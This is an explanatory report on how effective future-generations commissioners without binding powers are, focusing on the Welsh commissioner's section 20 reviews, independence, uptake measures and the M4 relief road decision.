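# How effective are future-generations commissioners and ombudsmen without binding powers?

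## What are future-generations commissioners, and what can they do without binding powers?

A future-generations commissioner is a public official with a legal mandate to represent the interests of people not yet born. Wales has had one since 2016, Israel had one from 2001 to 2005, and Hungary has had two versions of the post since 2008. Some of these officials are called ombudsmen or guardians, and sometimes a small commission does the job, so the general term is "future-generations office".

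Requiring a legal mandate keeps the group small. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a report by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues for the democracy-support organisation International IDEA, also lists a self-appointed ombudsperson in the Netherlands and a commissioner inside an Amsterdam teaching hospital, neither of whom holds public office. *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (Rose, 2024) covers the world's liberal democracies and also includes parliamentary committees and sustainability councils. It identifies 25 bodies in 17 countries, and 16 of those bodies still exist.

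Future-generations offices are partly modelled on a much older office, the parliamentary ombudsman, an official chosen by parliament who investigates public authorities and normally can only recommend a remedy. Sweden has had one since 1810. Its ombudsmen now receive almost 5,000 complaints a year. Their opinions are never binding, though they can prosecute officials in extreme cases and very rarely do. Unlike an ordinary ombudsman, a future-generations office has no complainants, so it has to work out for itself who would complain and about what.

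### People who cannot vote, lobby or sue

Someone who will be born in 2060 cannot vote in the next election or lobby a minister, and has no standing, the legal right to bring a case before a court. In a 1983 passage that Rose quotes, the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren complained that no special institution existed to secure representation for future people, and that representatives naturally attend to whoever can vote them in or out.

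Averchenkova and colleagues trace the bias to the combination of electoral terms of three to five years and issues whose full costs and benefits appear only long after the politicians who decided them have left. These issues include public debt, environmental damage, and investment in education and health. In Business News Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner Calls for 'Committee for the Future'*, Derek Walker, the present Welsh commissioner, estimates that around 360,000 people will be born in Wales in the next 20 years, roughly the population of Cardiff.

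Nobody can ask future generations what they want, so Rose calls the offices "proxies" and writes of "construed" interests, meaning interests that the office has to infer. The Israeli commissioner avoided guessing at preferences and tried to keep the widest range of choices open. Philosophers still disagree about whether any of this counts as representation. A commissioner who overruled an elected parliament would also have no mandate from voters, which is probably one reason legislators have mostly let these offices advise and kept the decision for themselves.

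### A scale of powers

From weakest to strongest, an office may be able to do the following.

1. Publish and advise. Walker called for Wales to stop approving new AI data centres until national guidance exists, as Price, in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, reported.
2. Demand information. During a formal review, the Welsh commissioner can require a public body to hand over whatever he considers relevant, unless another law forbids it.
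3. Investigate. Under section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* the commissioner can examine how well a public body takes account of its long-term impact, and must publish the findings. This is a section 20 review.
4. Trigger a duty to respond, a legal obligation to answer a recommendation in public and give reasons for not following it. Belgium's government owes its reasons to the Federal Council for Sustainable Development whenever it departs from the council's recommendations.
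5. Delay a decision. Israel's commissioner had a suspensive veto, a power to hold up a law for a time but not to defeat it.
6. Go to court. Hungary's first ombudsman for future generations had a legal right of action.
7. Order or veto. The Welsh Language Commissioner, who is not a future-generations office, sets legal standards and can impose consequences on bodies that fall short.

The example for the top of the scale has to come from outside the field. Rose's catalogue of instruments includes only features that at least one real body had. It contains a suspensive veto, but no outright veto or power to issue orders.

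An advisory power is a power to investigate, recommend or publish that leaves the final decision with someone else. A binding power, such as an order or a veto, by itself changes what others may lawfully do. A demand for information requires the body that receives it to hand over information, but not to change its plans. People disagree about whether a duty to respond or a power of delay counts as advisory or binding.

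Rose classes the duty to respond, suspensive vetoes and rights of legal action as "hard power" because, he argues, the recipient can no longer ignore the office. Only four of his 25 bodies ever had such a power. Walker, who has one, rates it less highly. He told the Senedd (Welsh Parliament) Equality and Social Justice Committee (2025) that public bodies must co-operate with a section 20 review and answer its recommendations, but are "not required to deliver on those recommendations".

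The statute is somewhat stronger than Walker's summary suggests, because it makes compliance the legal default. Under section 22, headed "Duty to follow recommendations", a public body must take all reasonable steps to do what a section 20 review recommends, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on an alternative course of action. If it declines, it must publish its reasons. But the body is the first to judge whether its reason is good, and it keeps the final decision, so the power to make recommendations is still advisory.

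The number of strong offices depends on whether a right to a reasoned answer counts as a "hard" power. Averchenkova and colleagues, citing Rose, conclude that Wales has the only operating body with hard powers. But Rose counts duties to give a reasoned answer as hard, and he reports that the Belgian council has a right to such an answer and still exists. The council is a stakeholder body with seats for employers, unions and environmental groups, not an independent commissioner, but by Rose's definition the claim about Wales looks too strong.

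When a duty to respond produces published answers, outsiders can also use them to calculate an uptake rate, the share of an office's recommendations that public bodies accepted or, on a stricter count, carried out. The answers do not establish attribution, meaning that the office caused a change, because a body can accept a recommendation to do what it was already planning.

The Welsh Government can also reject a recommendation. In autumn 2025 it rejected Walker's recommendation to protect spending on prevention, which he had made in his periodic report on public bodies and not in a formal review under section 20. He told the committee that he was frustrated and would publish all public bodies' responses and note which bodies had not responded. Publication was his only remedy short of opening a formal review.

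The power of delay is borderline for a different reason, which is that it fits both definitions. It binds during the delay, because parliament may not lawfully finish the bill until the delay ends. Parliament can then pass the same text unchanged, so the commissioner never has the final decision. A two-week delay makes little difference to a government in a quiet session, but it can stop a bill from passing if it comes just before a dissolution.

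The right to go to court is easier to classify as non-binding, because the judge makes the binding decision. It still gives a commissioner much more power than advice does, since a public body can no longer close the matter by publishing its reasons for not following the advice. The Welsh commissioner has no such right under the Act, but the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) recommended that the next Welsh Government consider adding one.

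### Regulator, champion, promoter

Wales has several commissioners. In November 2025, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, a lawyer and the deputy future generations commissioner, told the committee that they fall into three kinds.

A regulator sets minimum legal standards, checks whether organisations meet them and imposes consequences if they do not. Brousseau-Navarro's example was the Welsh Language Commissioner, whose decisions organisations can appeal to a special tribunal. A champion protects the rights of a particular group, as the Children's Commissioner and the Older People's Commissioner do. Champions usually work from a declaration of rights, and they can take up the case of an individual who asks for help. A promoter encourages and advises. Brousseau-Navarro compared promoters to coaches and called this role "the weakest model". She classed her own office as a promoter.

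The wording of the Act supports her view. Under section 18, the commissioner's general duty is to "promote" the sustainable development principle, to "encourage" public bodies to take more account of the long term, and to monitor how far they meet the objectives they set themselves. Those objectives would be hard to enforce, because a regulator needs a clear test of whether an organisation has complied, and here each organisation sets its own. Walker counted nearly 300 well-being objectives across the public bodies, with about 2,200 steps towards them and no common timescale.

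Giving the Welsh commissioner the stronger role of regulator or champion would take more than one amendment. A regulator would need standards and possibly a tribunal to hear appeals, which Brousseau-Navarro warned could be expensive. A champion would need a declaration of rights for future generations, which Wales lacks, though she thought the United Nations' 2024 Declaration on Future Generations might one day provide a basis. She also worried that enforcement work would use up the money now spent on advice and support.

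The officials who described their own office as underpowered want more powers and a bigger budget, so their assessment deserves some skepticism. Their comparison is also limited to Wales. An office that can investigate on its own initiative and require a reasoned public answer is among the stronger ones now operating internationally.

### Who can starve or close an office

An office with no binding powers depends heavily on being free to say unwelcome things. A parliament or government can penalize it for doing so in four main ways.

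The first is appointment. Under section 17 of the Act, Welsh ministers choose the commissioner after consulting the responsible Senedd committee. (The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes Walker's appointment to a cross-party group of the Senedd, which may have taken part in the selection, but the legal power belongs to ministers.) The executive had less say in Israel. According to Rose, a public committee vetted the candidates and nominated at least two, each with the support of at least four committee members. The Speaker of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, then appointed one in agreement with the House Committee. Candidates needed a relevant degree and five years' work in the field, and had to have stayed out of politics for two years.

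In Wales, the commissioner's clearest tie to government is funding. The office is legally separate from government. Under Schedule 2 to the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the commissioner is a corporation sole, a legal person distinct from whoever holds the post, and is not a servant or agent of the Crown. But the Welsh Government provides the office's money. Section 20 reviews cost extra, and the office used to save up reserves to pay for them until a change in accounting rules ended that. Walker told the committee that he had lost five members of staff, and that with enough resources he would carry out a review every six months. By March 2026 the office had completed only two, both under his predecessor, Sophie Howe. One of them examined the Welsh Government, its own funder.

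A commissioner who hopes for reappointment has a reason to go easy on whoever decides it. The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* give the Welsh commissioner's term as seven years, and Rose describes Howe's as a single term, which removes most of that incentive. Swedish ombudsmen serve four years and can seek another term.

Finally, whoever can change the founding law can end the office. Rose ranks legal foundations from none, through by-laws and ordinary statutes, to the constitution. Only the two Hungarian offices had constitutional backing, and the first lasted three years. An office can also end without repeal. In both Israel and France, the office stopped working because nobody filled the vacant posts, though it remained in law for years afterwards.

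It matters whether parliament or ministers control a commissioner's appointment and funding. Ministers can reduce a budget with little notice, while a parliament usually has to vote on it with the opposition present. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee saw ministerial control of the budget as a potential threat to the Welsh commissioner's independence and candour, and recommended transferring both appointment and funding to the Senedd in time for the next commissioner. Averchenkova and colleagues list the Welsh office as "accountable to Parliament", but that description fits the committee's proposal better than the current law.

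Depending on parliament is not always safer for an office than depending on the government, because a government with a disciplined majority also controls parliament. An office that scrutinises bills, as Israel's did, also criticises the legislature it depends on to survive. Sweden's ombudsmen avoid this conflict because they supervise courts and agencies, have no jurisdiction over members of parliament, and get their budget from parliament rather than the government. Any office's independence depends partly on whether the people it criticises also fund and appoint it.

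### The main offices

For the offices outside Wales, the dates below are Rose's. He worked mainly from legal documents and the bodies' own publications.

| Office | Dates | Who appoints | Strongest power | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: Knesset Commissioner for Future Generations | 2001–2005 | Speaker of the Knesset, with the House Committee's agreement | Suspensive veto | Closed; nobody refilled the post |
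| Hungary: Ombudsman for Future Generations | 2008–2011 | Parliament | Legal action in court | Replaced by the deputy commissioner |
| Hungary: Deputy Commissioner for Future Generations | 2012– | Parliament | Advice; reaches the government only through the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights | Operating |
| Malta: Guardian of Future Generations | 2012– | Linked to the sustainable-development ministry | Advice | Operating |
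| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | 2016– | Welsh ministers, after consulting a Senedd committee | Section 20 review with a duty to respond | Operating; Walker in post since March 2023 |

The Welsh office has also survived a change of government. The Plaid Cymru leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, became First Minister after the May 2026 election. Soon afterwards, in *A Warning from the Future*, the commissioner described his role as challenging the new government on its obligations to future generations (Walker, 2026). The Balearic Islands, by contrast, have a 2023 Future Generations Act that provides for a commission, but they had still not set it up when Averchenkova and colleagues wrote in 2026.

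## How can the influence of an advisory office be measured?

Survival is a poor measure of a future-generations office's influence, although it is the easiest thing to check and people often treat it as success. An office can survive because it has kept enough political support or caused little enough trouble, whether or not anyone follows its advice. *Governing for the Future* (Sarakbi, 2021), a University of Ottawa research paper on the Welsh commissioner, describes a "difficult balancing act between impact and longevity". If influencing policy makes enemies, an office may even have lasted because it had little effect.

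### What the usual measures miss

Counting accepted recommendations is easy wherever public bodies must answer in writing. An acceptance commits the body in public and gives critics something to quote later. But it is only a promise, and "accepted" has no fixed meaning. *Cymru Can* (2026), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' briefing for the new Welsh Government, reported that 22% of the office's 2025 recommendations had been "adopted" and 30% "accepted", without stating whether the 30% includes the 22%. It added that "many more" had been accepted in principle. A reader could fairly take the uptake rate to be 22%, 30%, 52% or higher.

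Some responses neither accept nor reject a recommendation. Jane Hutt (2026), then the minister responsible for the Act, left many of the recommendations for the next government to consider. She also endorsed 22 of the 23 recommendations for public bodies, which is easier when other organisations must do much of the work. The commissioner plans to ask the new government for an updated response by 1 November 2026, so the acceptance rate could change simply because Wales has new ministers.

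Counting the recommendations that public bodies carry out is a stricter measure, but the office or the body itself usually does the checking. It also encourages before-and-after comparisons. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales reports that all 13 public services boards, the local partnerships of councils, health boards and other services, are now working on climate risk assessments, compared with half before his 2025 report. He may well have caused the increase, but the practice was already common before the report, and there is no comparison group to show how fast it would have spread without him.

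A reversed decision is more persuasive evidence, because the original plan can be compared with the outcome. Reversals are rare, though, and a government that drops a plan usually has several reasons, such as cost or local opposition. Counting reversals also leaves out policies that a government adopted partly because of the office or its founding law. The Caerphilly Observer reported that Professor Calvin Jones finds it hard to imagine Mark Drakeford's government pressing ahead with a default 20mph speed limit without the Act. He may be right, but this is an informed guess about what would have happened without the Act, and it credits the Act rather than the commissioner.

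Changes in procedure leave a written record and can outlast a single decision. In December 2025 Hutt told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee (2025) that the remit letters setting out ministers' expectations of NHS bodies now included prevention among the key deliverables. She presented this as a response to one of the commissioner's recommendations. A remit letter is a real change, but it does not show that a health board has moved any money. The Institute of Welsh Affairs (IWA), a think tank, warned the committee about "future-generations washing", in which organisations adopt the Act's vocabulary and carry on as before. The committee also heard of research by Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University, who found that public bodies had made "no change" or only "simple changes" to how they involve the public.

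Mentions in parliamentary debate can show that an office has put a subject on the agenda, but they measure only attention. A hostile mention counts the same as a friendly one, and ministers can praise a commissioner while ignoring the advice. Attention among politicians is also a poor guide to attention elsewhere. Hutt said that awareness of the Act came up "so often in speeches and engagement", but the committee found in sessions with nearly 350 members of the public that awareness was generally low. Attendance figures and stakeholder surveys have the same weakness. The commissioner's 34 events in a year, and the survey in which 86% of respondents had a positive impression of his office, mostly reached people who already deal with it.

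### Accepted, carried out, caused: an invented example

In a hypothetical example, an office makes 50 recommendations. Public bodies accept 30 of them and carry out 18, but they had planned to do 12 of those 18 before the office recommended them.

| | Number | Share of all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations made | 50 | 100% |
| Accepted | 30 | 60% |
| Carried out | 18 | 36% |
| Carried out and not already planned | 6 | 12% |

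The office could truthfully state an uptake rate of 60% in its annual report, but the rate falls to 36% if only the recommendations that the bodies acted on are counted. Only six of the resulting changes, equal to 12% of the recommendations, could be credited to the office.

Even the 12% could be too high or too low. A campaign group or a new minister may have prompted some of the six, but the office may also have sped up some of the 12 planned changes or saved them from a budget cut. A plan may even have started with the office's own private advice a year earlier, in which case counting it as "already planned" understates the office's influence. Bodies also have a reason to understate that influence, since few managers like to admit that they needed a watchdog to tell them what to do. Budgets and board papers dated before the recommendation are better evidence of what a body had already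 planned than its staff's memories.

If the same office had predicted which 20 recommendations would be rejected and left them out, its acceptance rate would have risen from 60% to 100%, and the share carried out from 36% to 60%, but the same six things would have changed. An office can therefore get a good score by asking for little, or for what is about to happen anyway. This is a reason to publish the number of changes next to the percentage, and to have outsiders judge how far each recommendation departs from existing policy.

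A rejected recommendation can also succeed later by another route. In 2025 the commissioner asked for a post-legislative review of how the Act has worked since it passed. The Senedd committee took up the idea in March 2026, and Plaid Cymru promised a review in its manifesto. An uptake rate based on the first round of official responses would not include this later support.

### Influence that leaves no record

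A public body may change its plans because it expects the commissioner to intervene. For example, an official drafting a road scheme might drop the most damaging option before it reaches a board paper because the commissioner could open a section 20 review. This would leave no recommendation or reversal to record. If it happened often, it would be hard to tell from the office's record whether public bodies feared it or ignored it.

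Commissioners can always claim hidden influence, and the claim is hard to refute. It is more believable when officials face a real threat. In Wales the Act now covers 56 public bodies, but section 20 reviews have been so rare that most officials have had little reason to expect one. Bad publicity may worry them more. To find this kind of influence, a researcher would need early drafts and interviews with the officials who wrote them, preferably those who have since left and no longer have to defend the result.

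### The office, the Act and everything else

Changes are harder to attribute to the commissioner in Wales because the Act that created the office also gave public bodies legal duties and gave the Auditor General for Wales a role in checking how those bodies apply it. A change since 2016 could be due to any of the three. A government official told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that at least 11 other pieces of legislation interact significantly with the Act. Witnesses also pointed to Brexit, the pandemic and the rising cost of living, which took public bodies' attention away from long-term goals.

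Ministers sometimes promote the same causes as the commissioner, with more leverage. The commissioner lists public bodies' accreditation as Real Living Wage employers among his impacts. Hutt recalled that an education minister had once linked a funding increase for universities to paying that wage. The Act does not cover universities, so this does not explain the commissioner's figures, but it shows that the policy had other backers, at least one of whom could offer funding.

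Without better evidence, people rely on testimony. In a written Senedd answer (*WQ98173*, 2026), the Welsh Government called the commissioner "a leading contributory factor" in the socially responsible procurement duty of 2023. Governments do not usually like to admit that a watchdog pushed them into something, so the answer deserves some weight. But it came from Hutt, who has called the Act one of Wales's proudest achievements and had her own reasons to say it was working.

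National statistics are not useful for judging the office. Jones told the committee that the office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or roughly £1 for every £19,000. An improvement equal to 0.01% of that spending would be worth almost twice the office's budget, but nobody could detect it in figures on air quality or life expectancy. For the same reason, the recent fall in healthy life expectancy in Wales is not evidence that the commissioner has failed.

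### Comparing countries

There are too few offices to learn much by checking whether those with stronger powers achieve more. Rose found only four that ever had hard powers. Sarakbi found ten institutions comparable to the Welsh commissioner, but only five of them had enough documentation to be useful. Two of those five are a Finnish parliamentary committee and a Singaporean centre for strategic foresight, neither of which is much like an independent commissioner.

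Sarakbi uses these five cases to derive four features that help such an institution: independence, public and political engagement, a broad future-oriented scope, and legislative backing. All four sound plausible, but five cases cannot show which of them make a difference, because four features that can each be present or absent give 16 possible combinations. The paper's method, logic analysis, is in any case meant to assess a policy's design, not its effect.

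Comparing strong and weak offices doesn't isolate the effect of their legal powers, because parliaments don't assign those powers at random. A parliament that cares about the long term is more likely to create a strong office and to listen to it, so the office could look effective even if its powers made no difference. A government may also weaken or close an office that it finds too effective, and that office would then be counted as weak or short-lived.

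Much of the evidence also comes from commissioners, former commissioners and people who want more countries to have one. Averchenkova and colleagues drew on interviews with experts and stakeholders, as well as desk research and a database of climate laws. These people know the offices best, and there may be nobody else to ask. Still, their opinions can end up being presented as findings when one document cites another. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee noted "positive feedback" from stakeholders that the commissioner's office was good value for money, but warned that this was hard to assess. Four months later, the commissioner's briefing to ministers stated that the committee had "commented" that he and his team offer good value for money, and omitted the warning.

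### Has anyone evaluated the Welsh Act?

The Auditor General told the committee that he had not assessed the Act's value for money, and that the nature of the legislation would make this difficult, if not impossible. He still thought that better data, clearer information about the resources needed and the right performance measures would help public bodies apply the Act.

The Welsh Local Government Association, which represents councils, separated the question of whether implementing the Act is worth the cost, compared with not having it, from whether the activity it prompts produces savings, better services or wider social benefits. Answering the first question requires a comparison with a Wales without the Act, which is probably why the Auditor General's task is close to impossible. Judging the commissioner's office alone is easier. The IWA suggested that auditors or a Senedd committee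 trace what the office spends its money on and what that spending achieves.

The Welsh Government has slowly begun work on a wider evaluation. In September 2024 it agreed to review possible approaches. In May 2025 Hutt announced that a policy fellow from the Economic and Social Research Council, a UK research funder, would design an evaluation and carry out the first stage of a study likely to take several years. The government then said that she would consider a report on that first stage in the autumn.

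By December the fellow, Adrian Kay, had delivered a report on the potential scope of an evaluation. The government had not published it, and officials were working out options and costs. The government had also said that a future minister would decide whether to go ahead, and a committee member, Sioned Williams, asked what Kay's work had been for. The commissioner complained that he would have expected to be much more closely involved, although Hutt believed that Kay had interviewed him.

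The full evaluation does not appear to have begun by early October 2026. In July, the commissioner wrote that he looked forward to working on the review Plaid Cymru had promised. The Welsh Government's *Programme for Government sets "a new ambition for Wales"* (2026), which announced the new government's plans in September, names waiting lists, living costs, jobs, schools and child poverty as priorities but mentions neither a review nor an evaluation. The announcement is short, so the omission does not prove that ministers have dropped the idea. The UK government has not carried out the evaluation either. When the Cabinet Office was asked in 2024 to assess the effectiveness of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, it replied that this was a matter for Wales.

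The Senedd committee wants a rapid review, with draft findings by June 2027, to settle which changes to make to the law. This is different from an evaluation, and ministers could finish the review and amend the Act before anyone has measured the effects of the existing version.

### What a good evaluation would compare

An evaluation should study decisions, because the outcomes may take decades. Hutt described the Act as a 20-year programme. An evaluator could sample the commissioner's recommendations, including rejected ones, and compare what each body was planning beforehand with what it did two or three years later. Doing the same for similar issues that the commissioner never raised would give some idea of how much would have changed anyway.

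Wales also offers a few natural comparisons. Ministers have added eight public bodies to the 48 that the Act already covered, so an evaluator could check whether the new bodies' decisions changed after they joined, compared with those of the other 48. But eight is a small sample, and ministers chose the bodies by set criteria rather than at random. Organisations outside the Act are also an imperfect comparison, because some, including universities and the Football Association of Wales, have adopted its ideas voluntarily. English councils might be a better comparison for services that both countries run in similar ways. All of these comparisons would measure the effect of the Act more than that of the commissioner.

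The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales could test part of his office's work cheaply. He reports that 32 public bodies have committed to mapping how much they spend on prevention, and that his staff are helping five of them. If the office drew lots to decide which of the other 27 to help next, it could compare the bodies that got help early with those still waiting. In principle it could also draw lots for section 20 reviews, but two reviews in ten years would be far too few for a comparison.

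## What has the Welsh commissioner changed since 2016?

Since nobody has evaluated the Welsh Act or the commissioner's office, the case for the commissioner's influence depends on individual decisions. The best known is the M4 relief road near Newport, which First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled in 2019 after the commissioner opposed it. But his published reasons were cost and environmental harm, and he disagreed with the commissioner about what the Act required. The evidence is better for less visible changes, such as the 2023 procurement duty and the new wording of NHS remit letters. Even the Act's supporters accept that it has not yet changed how the Welsh public sector as a whole works.

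### How the Act works

The Act gives 56 public bodies, including the Welsh Government, two connected duties. Under the well-being duty, each body must maximise its contribution to seven national goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities, a vibrant culture and a thriving Welsh language. The Act's definition of "resilient" is mainly about nature and begins with a biodiverse natural environment. Each body then sets its own well-being objectives and takes steps towards them.

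The other duty is to follow the sustainable development principle, which means meeting present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The Act breaks this down into five ways of working. Suppose a council wants to close a swimming pool to balance this year's budget. It would have to consider:

- the long term: what the town will need in 20 years, as well as this year's saving;
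- prevention: whether less exercise now will mean more illness later;
- integration: how the closure affects the council's other objectives, and those of bodies such as the health board;
- collaboration: whether another organisation could help to run the pool or pay for it;
- involvement: what the people who use the pool think, including groups that councils seldom hear from.

Caer Smyth, a legal scholar at Cardiff University, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that the courts could probably enforce parts of the Act, including the duty to take account of the five ways of working. But she described these as procedural duties, which govern how a body decides, not what it decides. A council could fulfil them and still close a swimming pool. The Welsh Sports Association complained to the committee that public bodies still respond to short-term pressures by cutting optional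 services that do long-term good.

The Act also created public services boards. Each includes at least the local council, the health board, the fire authority and Natural Resources Wales, the environmental regulator. Every five years, each board must assess well-being in its area and write a plan. Vale of Glamorgan Council told the committee that preparing the assessment and plan takes up nearly half of each five-year cycle. The boards cannot employ staff or hold money, and Denbighshire County Council said the bodies with funding generally make the decisions outside the boards.

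National indicators are supposed to measure progress towards the goals, but public bodies don't have to use them to monitor their own work. A council can therefore meet all its own objectives without anyone being able to tell how much it has contributed to the national goals.

### Two watchdogs with overlapping jobs

The commissioner advises public bodies, promotes the Act, and carries out research and reviews. The Auditor General for Wales examines whether public bodies followed the sustainable development principle when they set their objectives and chose steps to meet them. Each must publish a report on the Act every Senedd term, and both did so in 2020 and 2025.

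Adrian Crompton, the Auditor General, told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that his office really examines only how bodies set their objectives, and that he would like to look more broadly at how they apply the Act. One of his officials added that the line between these examinations and the commissioner's monitoring isn't always clear. The two offices have a memorandum of understanding to manage the overlap, but the committee heard that this depended on the individuals involved, not the Act. Crompton doubted that anyone starting again would design the duties this way.

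### A section 20 review, step by step

A section 20 review, the commissioner's strongest power, works like this:

1. The commissioner chooses a public body and a question. Nobody has to complain first, and ministers do not have to agree.
2. The body must take part and provide the relevant information.
3. The commissioner examines the evidence, which can cover the body's objectives, its progress towards them and its use of the five ways of working.
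4. The commissioner publishes the findings, with any recommendations.
5. The body publishes a response, which has to explain any refusal.

The formal procedure ends when a body publishes its response to a review. A body could publish a cooperative response and then do very little, and the commissioner would have to find this out through ordinary monitoring or start a new review. Howe, the previous commissioner, asked the Senedd committee for a provision that would let commissioners formally follow up a review with the bodies concerned.

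### The reviews so far

Of Howe's two reviews, the first looked at how public bodies buy goods and services, and the second at the Welsh Government itself.

Procurement is the more promising case for influence, because a change in the law followed the commissioner's review. The government praised the commissioner's part in the 2023 procurement duty, but that praise doesn't show how much the review itself added. Hutt also told the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee that section 20 powers can lead to change and influence other legislation. But she was arguing that the commissioner did not need stronger powers, so she had a reason to praise the existing ones.

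The IWA told the committee that section 20 is rarely used and takes a lot of resources, and that it is unclear whether the reviews have led to any change. The committee still concluded that commissioners had used the power effectively, but its report gives no example of a decision that either review altered. It may have been relying on Howe, who testified that the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a public body to act. That is plausible for Howe, who had used the power, but the threat must have weakened under Walker, who completed no reviews in his first three years.

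There may now be a third Section 20 review. The commissioner's website has a page titled *Section 20 Review – Project Ynni* (2026) (*ynni* is Welsh for energy). The title does not name a public body or show that Walker has formally opened a review, so the committee's count of two is still the safest figure.

### Did the commissioner stop the M4 relief road?

The M4 is the main motorway into south Wales and is badly congested around Newport. The Welsh Government proposed 23 km of new six-lane motorway south of the city. According to Smyth's *‘You can’t legislate for a culture change’*, the route would have cut through four Sites of Special Scientific Interest (protected wildlife sites) on the Gwent Levels, an area of wetland and drainage channels. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) reports that Carwyn Jones, then First Minister, promised in 2015 that the road would cost "nowhere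 near" £1 billion. By the time the road was cancelled, the government's figure was £1.32 billion in 2015 prices, or £1.57 billion in 2019 prices. BBC News (2019) gave it as £1.4 billion. The government had already spent £114 million developing the scheme.

A public inquiry sat for 83 days between February 2017 and March 2018. In *Summary Proof of Evidence*, Howe (2017) argued that the road was not in the best interests of future generations, that the government had not properly applied the five ways of working, and that £1 billion could do more good elsewhere. This was bold, since she was only in her second year as commissioner and ministers had appointed her and paid for her office. In its closing submission, the government called her suggestions that the road conflicted with the Act "wholly unwarranted", as reported by Clark (2018) in *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road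 criticism*.

The inquiry was also an early test of the Act. *Being Reasonable* (Smyth, 2020), a doctoral thesis based on interviews and observation of the inquiry, describes how the two sides argued over whether the scheme complied, and notes that some participants called it a test case. The Act was at a disadvantage because it came late in the scheme's development. A coordinator at Natural Resources Wales told Smyth that the regulator had concentrated on the specific advice that older laws required. The coordinator's evidence included some material on the wider ecosystem, but the coordinator was nervous about being questioned on it.

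The inspector, William Wadrup, recommended building the road. He found a "compelling case" for it, and none of the 28 alternatives he considered was better than the published scheme. Drakeford rejected the road in June 2019, although he and Wadrup agreed on some points.

| | Inspector's report | First Minister's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | At least sound value for money, and probably good; whether the government could afford it was outside the inquiry's scope | Accepted that the road could be good value, but the government would not fund it. Sufficient reason to refuse |
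| Environment | Significant harm to the Gwent Levels, which planned work could satisfactorily mitigate in the medium term | Substantial harm to protected sites and permanent harm to the historic landscape, outweighing the benefits. Also sufficient reason to refuse |
| The 2015 Act | The government had fairly represented its requirements | Refusing the road would not breach it |

In his decision letter, *Various Schemes and Orders in Relation to the M4 Corridor around Newport*, Drakeford (2019) gave cost as his first reason for refusing the road. The Cabinet had concluded on 29 April 2019 that it would take too much from other capital projects. Drakeford reasoned that he could not justify forcing people to sell their land for a road that nobody was going to build in the foreseeable future. He added that he would have refused even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight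 to the environmental damage than the inspector did.

The letter covers the Act in one short paragraph near the end, in a list of other legal duties. Drakeford concluded there that refusing permission would not breach the Act, and that the Act did not oblige him to authorise a road that would not be built. He was answering a possible argument that the Act supported the road, perhaps because the road would make Wales more prosperous. He also listed the government's well-being objectives among the material he had considered, but did not mention the commissioner.

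In a Senedd speech the same day, which Smyth quotes, Drakeford said he had carefully read both the commissioner's evidence and the government barrister's reply. He rejected the idea that a development has to satisfy all seven goals equally, and thought some balancing between them was inevitable. He also did not dispute the inspector's view that the government had represented the Act fairly. Howe got the outcome she wanted, even though Drakeford did not accept her interpretation of the Act.

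Howe may still have influenced the decision. Ministers write decision letters with a court challenge in mind, and a careful lawyer would keep the reasons narrow. A First Minister who has read a commissioner's evidence closely may give more weight to nature without mentioning it in his reasons. Howe saw the decision as consistent with her case, calling it brave and welcoming the fact that the government had considered the needs of current and future generations (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019).

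But many others had made the environmental case, including Natural Resources Wales and the Gwent Wildlife Trust. UK Human Rights Blog's *M4 Newport relief road scrapped* (2019) suggests that the objectors' own witnesses persuaded Drakeford, and quotes him paying tribute to local and national campaigners. The blog is published by a barristers' chambers that had supplied part of the objectors' legal team. The government had also declared a climate emergency only weeks before the decision. Senedd Research notes that Jones was expected to decide before he stepped down as First Minister in December 2018, but the decision passed to Drakeford, his successor. And if the Cabinet was unwilling to pay for the road, it would probably have failed whatever Howe had said.

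Howe was a prominent public opponent of the road, but one of several. The claim that she or the Act stopped it conflicts with the reasons given by the man who made the decision. She seems to have realised that the legal question had gone against her. Within three weeks she had arranged a meeting with the government about what Clark (2019), in *M4 decision reveals tensions over Future Generations Act*, described as fundamental differences over how to interpret the Act. If ministers can trade the Act's goals off against one another, a future government with more money could approve a similar road and claim to have complied.

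### What happened to the 2025 recommendations

The commissioner's 2025 report made 50 recommendations. According to his office's figures, either 15 or 26 were "adopted" or "accepted", depending on whether the two groups overlap. The other 24 to 35 were rejected or received a weaker answer, such as acceptance in principle.

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee endorsed five of these recommendations and published the government's answers to them and to all four of the Auditor General's recommendations from the same year.

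| Subject | Answer to the commissioner | Answer to the Auditor General |
|---|---|---|
| Review or evaluation of the Act | "Considering positively for the future" | Accepted in principle |
| Longer-term funding for public bodies | Accepted in principle | Accepted in principle |
| Money for prevention | Rejected | Rejected |
| Simpler partnership structures | Accepted in principle | No recommendation |
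| Mapping of spending on prevention | Accepted in principle | No recommendation |
| Measuring public bodies' performance | No recommendation | Accepted in principle |

The government accepted six of the nine only in principle, rejected two and left one open. These nine are probably harder than average, because the committee chose five of them for their importance and most would require ministers to change budgets, structures or the law.

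The Welsh Government told the Auditor General that it already considers longer-term funding each year when it sets its budget, and that UK budgets and election dates limit what it can do. It accepted "in principle" that public bodies should map their spending on prevention, but objected to making them all use one method. The commissioner had asked for them to use a definition that his office had already agreed with the government. He has had more success going directly to the bodies, many of which have committed to the mapping.

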